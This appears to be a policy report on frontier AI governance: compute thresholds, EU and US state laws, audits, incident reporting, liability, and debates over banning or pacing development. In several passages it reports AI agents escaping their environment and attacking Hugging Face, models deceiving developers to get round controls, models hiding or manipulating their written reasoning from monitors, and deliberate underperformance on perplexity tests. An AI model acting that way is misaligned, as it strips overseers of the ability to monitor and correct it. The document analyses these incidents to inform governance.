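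Two cases show how promises to share gains can fail. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit. It removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares may be worth more than the old promise if OpenAI does moderately well, but far less if it earns the sort of windfall the limit was meant to share.

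A promise to share the gains is harder to break if someone has the right to sue to enforce it. Shares that citizens already own are safer than a payment that a legislature must approve each year. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies that sign the Windfall Clause to make small payments well before any windfall, partly because a company that has been paying would find it harder to claim in court that it never meant to be bound.

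### Gains that fall in a few countries

A government can tax capital only if the capital or its owner is within its tax jurisdiction. Suppose a country produces 100 and its firms adopt a foreign company's AI because their competitors do. Output rises to 120, but 30 of it goes abroad in fees and profits, so the country's income falls to 90. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country might still fall, because the biggest winners live elsewhere.

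Poor countries could also lose their usual route out of poverty, selling cheap labour to richer ones. Call centres and back offices in the Philippines employ more than 1.5 million people, largely in tasks that language models do well. O'Keefe and colleagues say one of the clause's main advantages over taxes is that it can send money across borders. Even so, $209 billion shared among everyone in the world is about $26 each. Shared among only the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, it would give each about $260 a year, which would matter a great deal to them but would not replace an industry.

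A country without its own AI companies could tax foreign ones on their sales to its residents, since sales are much harder to move abroad than a head office. Canada passed such a tax on digital services but dropped it in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments acting together have done little better. More than 130 of them agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but the Trump administration rejected the deal in January 2025 and later won an exemption from its main rules for American companies, the ones most likely to earn a windfall from AI.

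## Which tools can governments and companies use now, and how well do they work?

A share of the gains from AI would not make up for a catastrophe, so most existing rules aim to prevent one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the most capable models need their own rules.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and specialists are poor at predicting them. GovAI reported that by the end of 2025 language models had passed thresholds relevant to epidemic risk that experts had not expected them to pass until after 2030. Released models are also hard to keep safe, since a company can't foresee every way that millions of users might bypass its safeguards.

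AI abilities spread beyond the companies that develop them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although researchers later found that the imitation fell short of ChatGPT.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards for testing and releasing models, reports that would let officials see what developers were doing, and some way to make companies comply. They considered voluntary certification, an authority that could fine companies, and licences that developers would need before releasing a model and perhaps before training it. They thought only the riskiest activities would justify a licence. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and licences can protect established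 companies from newcomers, so their caution about licensing counts in the proposal's favour.

Reporting duties have since become law in the European Union, California and New York, and all three can fine developers. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the riskiest models to test them by state-of-the-art methods, but Europe has not yet adopted an official standard, so for now developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice. Neither the EU nor any American state requires a licence. China comes closest, because companies there need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the review deals largely with political content.

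### Compute as a lever

To enforce any of these rules, officials have to know who is training a powerful model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is a particularly good place to look. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute has four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
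- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, the machines that print circuits, and manufacturing.

Governments could use these properties in several ways. Cloud companies could report customers who run very large training jobs, much as banks report large cash deposits. Officials could give safety researchers cheap access to chips. Engineers might design chips that start a large run only if several parties approve. Sastry and colleagues warn that some of these ideas still need basic research, and that careless versions would threaten privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing, so compute rules would miss a small specialised model that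 could, for example, design toxins.

### What the thresholds catch

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models a law covers. In the EU, a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, though its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

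An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in nearly ten months. A start-up could rent that many chips for a month, but only a rich company could afford them for ten.

The number of models above a fixed training-compute threshold grows quickly as chip performance improves and companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast published by GovAI, assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training released models, and that developers will divide it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

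| Year | Models above 10²⁵ by year's end: median (90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ by year's end: median (90% range) | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 |

The median forecast is that developers will release 48 models above the EU's threshold in 2028, nearly one a week. The laws won't cover all of them, since some will never go on sale in Europe or America. When Kumar and Manning tested the same method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within its predicted ranges, but that test covered only four years.

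The last column shows an alternative, a threshold that moves with the largest model, which would give regulators a steady workload of about 15 models a year. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help someone make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when a moving threshold might no longer cover it. A regulator could use both a fixed and a moving threshold, with light duties for old models and detailed tests for only the newest.

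### How inference gets round the thresholds

Thresholds count the compute that goes into training, so they miss what a model gains from inference scaling (more compute on each question). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

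Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 (10⁴) times the normal compute on a question. That adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, to the exponent, so the model should perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations. The studies behind the rule support multipliers from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0.7, which gives a range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

The trick doesn't always work, because many models stop improving long before they use that much compute. The gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where the model can check its answers. Ord expects developers to keep raising the point at which models stop improving, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

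Regulators could count inference towards the threshold, but Ord points out that the law would then cover the use of a model and not just the model. The law might cover a system when a hedge fund ran it but not when a student did. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this would make the threshold less clear. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not always track exactly how much compute they used in training. Small models can also gain much of a large one's ability through distillation.

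Training compute therefore works as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the research on thresholds, and calls for separate rules on inference. A model above a compute threshold warrants closer scrutiny, but one below it may still be dangerous.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Legislators could regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies that meet a threshold such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law could cover everything a large developer does, including its security, its treatment of whistleblowers and the models it uses only internally. It would also keep working if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training. But it would miss a small company that builds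 something dangerous, perhaps by adapting a model whose weights are public.

California and New York combine a compute test with a revenue test, placing their heaviest duties on developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The revenue test exempts start-ups, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion without a product. A test based on research spending would be better.

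### What the laws require

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The table compares the EU's additional requirements for models with systemic risk with large developers' duties in two states.

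| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its infrastructure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
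| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York measures as evidence of a consensus on the core rules for frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to turn that consensus into federal law and then override state rules on the same risks. Congress has so far refused to override state rules without a federal standard.

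Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued it over an injury, which would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. But certifiers would have competed for customers, and a developer could have chosen the least demanding one.

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's law but only $1 million under California's. The EU can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so only the European law threatens a large developer with serious losses. The state laws rely more on publicity and on employees who report wrongdoing.

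### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally order changes. Christoph gives a maximum fine of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but *Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets a 3 per cent limit for these offences, as it does for others.

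The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

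In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

A case would test whether the Act covers unreleased research models. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and such a model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers risks that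 stem from a model's development. But the article applies only to general-purpose models, so a court might find that it does not cover a research model. Amending the Act to cover internal use would be safer than relying on the official's interpretation.

The AI Office also lacks staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In October the Commission's procedure for fines was still a draft, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The draft gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Under a similar law for online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At that speed, a fine for the break-ins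 of 2026 would arrive in 2028 or 2029, when the models involved will be obsolete. The power to demand information matters more, because the AI Office can use it within weeks.

### Safety frameworks

Companies' own frameworks remain the most detailed rules on dangerous abilities. A framework can work only if the company has tests that detect an ability in time, safeguards ready before they are needed, and managers willing to follow it even when that hurts the business.

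Company safety frameworks have changed some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy reserved for that level of risk. This is good evidence that a framework can make a company spend money on precautions, but much weaker evidence that one could stop a release. Anthropic has since dropped the language that many readers took as a promise to stop releases.

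SB 53 makes these documents partly binding. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, but it writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. Because companies can be fined for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to word them vaguely. A regulator could limit this by setting minimum content for the frameworks.

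### Audits and embedded evaluators

Companies are poorly placed to judge their own compliance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that the risks are inherently hard to assess and that developers do not follow best practices in risk management, two problems beyond those raised in the case for frontier regulation. It recommends an internal audit team. GovAI has studied reviews by outsiders.

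Reviewers need access, expertise and independence, and independence is difficult when the company pays them. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved its accounts.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the accuracy of an audit depends on how auditors are hired, paid and checked. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer, but the lesson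 about who hires the auditor should also apply to AI companies, which hire their own auditors under the White House accord.

Outside review of AI developers has had some effect. OpenAI says the METR and Redwood pilot led it to fix some weaknesses in its monitoring.

Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators should work permanently inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Permanent evaluators could see research models before release, the stage at which the summer's incidents began. They would also see a company's routine behaviour, which it can change for a six-day visit.

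The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. It moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and they report to an agency that can shut down the reactor. AI companies' promises of access for evaluators don't create such an agency. An evaluator who found a serious danger would need the right to tell a government, and a contract that the company couldn't cancel in retaliation. The evaluators' first public disagreement with a host company will be a better test of their independence than any statement about access.

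### Incident reporting

Reports of accidents and near misses let officials and rival developers learn from a failure before it happens again. A good reporting system needs to protect the people who report, as aviation's does. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of safety problems, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly.

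Incident reporting by AI companies has already prompted official action, since the EU sent its October questions after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. But the companies chose how much to disclose, and the legal definitions leave large gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, would not qualify on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but not during tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether an incident meets any of these conditions.

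OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, has a similar gap. It would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Six weeks later, OpenAI's undeployed agents attacked Hugging Face. The blueprint separately proposes regular outside assessments of models that companies use internally. A better rule would require a report whenever an AI gains access to a computer system without permission, regardless of who owns that system or whether anyone was hurt.

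### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if no regulator foresaw it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls within days and introduced them a month later. Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits over harm to children, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Bad publicity would also have pushed both companies towards these changes, so they can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

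Liability depends on a victim who can show what caused the harm and a defendant who can pay. Neither condition holds in the worst cases, because a company can't lose more than it owns and a large enough disaster may leave no court to hear the claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add the expected cost of the catastrophe to the damages. If an accident did $100 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the court would add $1 billion.

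This would make near misses expensive while the company could still pay. But a court would have to estimate the odds of something that never happened, and experts would disagree by factors of a hundred or more. Legislators could at least avoid weakening existing liability. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", though that wording would still allow narrower exemptions.

### Resilience

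Some measures reduce harm without restricting AI, and they work whichever country's model an attacker uses. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen.

In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a team led by Microsoft, used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the redesigned versions. The team worked with the software's makers on a patch before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 per cent would be dangerous in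 practice. Where screening is voluntary, a buyer can also look for a supplier that skips it.

AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws at scale. In August 2025, at the end of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the finalists' AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. However, patches protect systems only once they are installed. In 2017 hackers stole the records of about 147 million people from the credit company Equifax through a flaw whose patch had been available for two months. Hospitals and water companies need staff and money to install patches, and OpenAI's blueprint recommends that the government invest in defences of this kind.

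Resilience helps least when a developer loses control of its own AI, because patching a hospital protects only one of many possible targets. Governments also tend to cut resilience budgets after a few quiet years, because prevented attacks don't make the news.

### Matching tools to obstacles

None of these tools settles the rivalry between the United States and China, though compute records could help to verify an agreement between them.

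| Tool | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Officials don't know which developers to watch | Small models that use a lot of compute on each question |
| Binding duties on large developers | Careful companies fear losing ground to careless ones | Developers outside the law's reach |
| Safety frameworks | Legislators can't write detailed rules as fast as models change | Pressure on a company to relax its own rules |
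| Audits | Outsiders can't check what companies claim | Auditors who depend on the companies they check |
| Embedded evaluators | Danger can arise in research, before any release | Who acts when an evaluator finds a problem |
| Incident reports | Officials and rivals learn about failures late | Incidents that fall outside the legal definition |
| Liability | Harm falls on people outside the company | Harm larger than the company can pay for |
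| Resilience | Dangerous abilities spread to people and countries that ignore the rules | Loss of control inside a developer |

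## Should development be stopped, paced, hurried or adapted to?

Audits, incident reports and liability leave companies free to build more capable AI, so people who agree about those tools can still disagree sharply about whether development should continue, and how fast. Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence. Many employees of the AI companies, and some of their leaders, want a way to control the pace. The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China. Some analysts want governments to adapt as the technology develops, beginning with measures they are unlikely to regret.

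### Prohibition

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) also calls for a ban, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it.

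This position assumes that some mistakes cannot be corrected. OpenAI could fix the flaws that let its agents escape in 2026, but if a superintelligent system escaped, people might be unable to fix anything. A lead over rivals would then be worthless, because the disaster would also harm whoever was ahead. China would therefore have its own reason to stop, provided its leaders believed in the danger as firmly as Miotti does.

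Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so a workable ban has to cover the steps towards it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and several co-authors, proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence that would also cover AI able to break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of theirs, so the ban would now apply to models that already exist. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a blunter measure, a moratorium on building new data centres until strong national safeguards are in place. Inspectors could easily enforce that, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

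A ban would become harder to enforce over time. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, halving the compute needed every eight months, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²³ in five years. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in about five months. This is why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggest that nobody should hold more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that reliably stopping open models that could help make bioweapons would require "massive government intrusion into private life", which he would not accept.

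Supporters of a ban can reply that algorithms would improve more slowly if most researchers had to work on something else, and that even an imperfect ban would delay superintelligence by years. But researchers would have to use those years to find a way to make superintelligence safe. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress on alignment has mostly come along with progress in AI generally. His examples are training on human feedback and reading a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once models reasoned in writing. If he is right, a ban would delay some of the research needed to lift it. How much is unclear, since today's models already evade oversight and give researchers plenty to study.

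### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. The signers included Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence.

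The signers asked for less than the headlines suggested, and did not call for a pause. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. On this reading, most signers want better chatbots, doctors and science as much as their opponents do, and fear only the sudden acceleration that could follow if AI took over AI research.

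The letter's request assumes the problem the race model describes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". In their statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they call coordinated pacing "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so they evidently don't expect their own laws to be enough.

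*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of 12 September, proposes embedded evaluators first, then coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. A company can let evaluators in by itself, but the later steps depend on its rivals and other governments. The order is sensible because evaluators could give rivals some of the evidence they need to trust an agreement, and an agreement among American companies would give Washington something to offer Beijing.

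Pachocki had written six days earlier that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a set of safety standards, which he would then make mandatory. His main reason is that an important safeguard is wearing out. OpenAI's models reason in writing before they answer, and the company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Staff and software can then read it for signs of trouble. Pachocki gives three reasons why this works less well than it did:

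- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry in a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). First, developers should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Second, developers should pass each new threshold of capability only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold,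 they would have to show that people can still monitor the model. A year earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company had treated a slowdown of the whole field as a question for later.

The case for pacing assumes that alignment is difficult but that more time would help, and that rivals would slow down too. The signers of the July letter work for American companies. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept theirs, the lead would last a year, and if the Americans stopped, it would last six months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, as the American companies imply when they complain about distillation. Unless China slows down too, pacing gains only limited time, and its supporters have to say what they would do with it.

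### Could perplexity serve as a shared limit?

An agreement on pace also needs something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

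log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

For example, if a model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be 1.04. Its perplexity, where lower is better, would be e^1.04, or about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI published its scores on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The OpenAI figures below come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which also gives Microsoft's figures. The third column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, and the averages in that column are geometric means.

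| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI or Microsoft reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | About level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics |
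| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, but doesn't know which |

The measure has an advantage over counting compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same chips, the perplexity score falls but the compute count stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before anyone has used the model, which matters after a summer in which unreleased systems did much of the damage.

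However, perplexity does not measure what developers add after this first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone, the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests rose about sixtyfold. An agreement that capped only perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, among others listed in Mint's *Explained*, and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements.

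Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two equally good models read the same file, and the sum of the logarithms is −800 for both. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,100, the models score 0.80 and 0.73. That difference is about half the distance between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics. Microsoft could compare its model directly only because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had permission to use OpenAI's test file. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by the file's size in bytes instead, which would remove this problem, but companies would still need a common test file.

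A limit would also give companies a reason to look worse on the test, whereas they usually cheat on benchmarks to look better. A company could, for instance, leave some code out of its training data, so that its model scored badly on a test made of code while improving at everything else. An outside tester would therefore need several kinds of secret test material and access to the model itself.

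Perplexity fits OpenAI's second principle better than its first. Better prediction is one reason models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so falling perplexity is a sensible warning that monitoring may soon get harder. It doesn't show how smart a model is relative to people. Nobody has published a score for human programmers on OpenAI's file, and a model that beat them at predicting the next token might still be worse at running a software project. Limits relative to human ability would need tests that both people and machines take, and the results would be uneven, since AI already exceeds people at some tasks and trails them at others.

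PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. So far perplexity is useful for tracking one company's progress, and it could become one of several measures that trigger closer testing, but it isn't ready to serve as a limit that binds every developer.

### Do calls for pacing serve the incumbents?

The companies proposing these limits are already ahead, and critics suspect them of trying to stay there. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing for Townhall, calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "dubious". The companies' conduct has given critics further grounds for suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that Pachocki's September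 essay appeared on the same day as an OpenAI post reporting that its researchers now got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its public share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

The writer Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge against Amodei and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but it is easier to see what people and companies give up. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its position by publishing its scores, and it lost time when it paused in September. Many of the letter's signers presumably own shares that would be worth more if their employers grew faster.

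A limit can help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its design. If every developer had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company at 0.72 would have to stop almost at once, while one at 0.82 could keep improving until it caught up. A simple cap therefore helps followers and holds back the leader. Licences and expensive safety demonstrations, by contrast, help the leaders if start-ups have to meet them too.

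A joint limit on AI development could benefit the leading companies as a group. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, the tobacco companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose, because the ban ended a competition that no company could quit on its own without losing ground. AI companies spend billions on training runs that mainly keep them level with each other, so a joint limit might save them a great deal of money. The danger from AI would be no less real, but the savings are a good reason not to let the companies write the limit, check their own compliance and then receive an antitrust exemption for it. The charge that a limit serves the leaders would be much weaker if a public body set it, outsiders checked compliance and smaller developers were exempt.

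### Speed

Trump has dismissed worries that AI threatens human existence and said that his priority is to keep America's lead over China, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. The libertarian magazine Reason similarly argues in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) that a moratorium would give rivals a dangerous advantage. It describes a nineteenth-century cartoon of a lineman's body smouldering in electric wires, and says it was good that nobody banned electricity in 1889.

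If China would keep going whatever the United States did, and a lead brought lasting power, the United States would hand that power to China by stopping. Both conditions are uncertain. The two governments have only begun to explore what they might agree on, and rivals currently catch up within months. In September 2026 Dean Ball, who later went to work for OpenAI, criticized the comparison of AI development to a race. He asked why he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines that neither country can control. To answer him, supporters of speed would have to show that American developers can control their systems or that losing control is unlikely.

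Defence against other AI is a better argument for speed than rivalry is. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure computer networks, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He still doesn't accept that development should be hurried, and he adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. Better models do help defenders, but only as quickly as organisations can install the fixes.

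Some people want to speed up the uses of AI and slow down AI research. Thayer cites an estimate that developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run models for users, and proposes that each commit to at least 75 per cent. He wants the government to use AI to cure cancer before the end of Trump's term, and argues that computation may now be the bottleneck in medicine. Trials on patients would still take years, so his deadline looks unrealistic even if the research goes well.

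The 75 per cent rule would also restrain research less than it seems. Suppose a company now uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research, and its total compute quadruples in a year. Under the rule it could then use 100 units for research, two-thirds more than before. An AI agent doing AI research also counts as a running model, so officials would need to define which work serves the public. Thayer expects evaluators working under the White House accord to check compliance, but the accord's auditors are meant to check safety controls.

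### Adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor favour adaptation because they think AI is a normal technology. Ball reached a similar position in 2025 even though he thought superintelligence was likely. He told Wiblin that he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but thought most proposals for governing it were premature.

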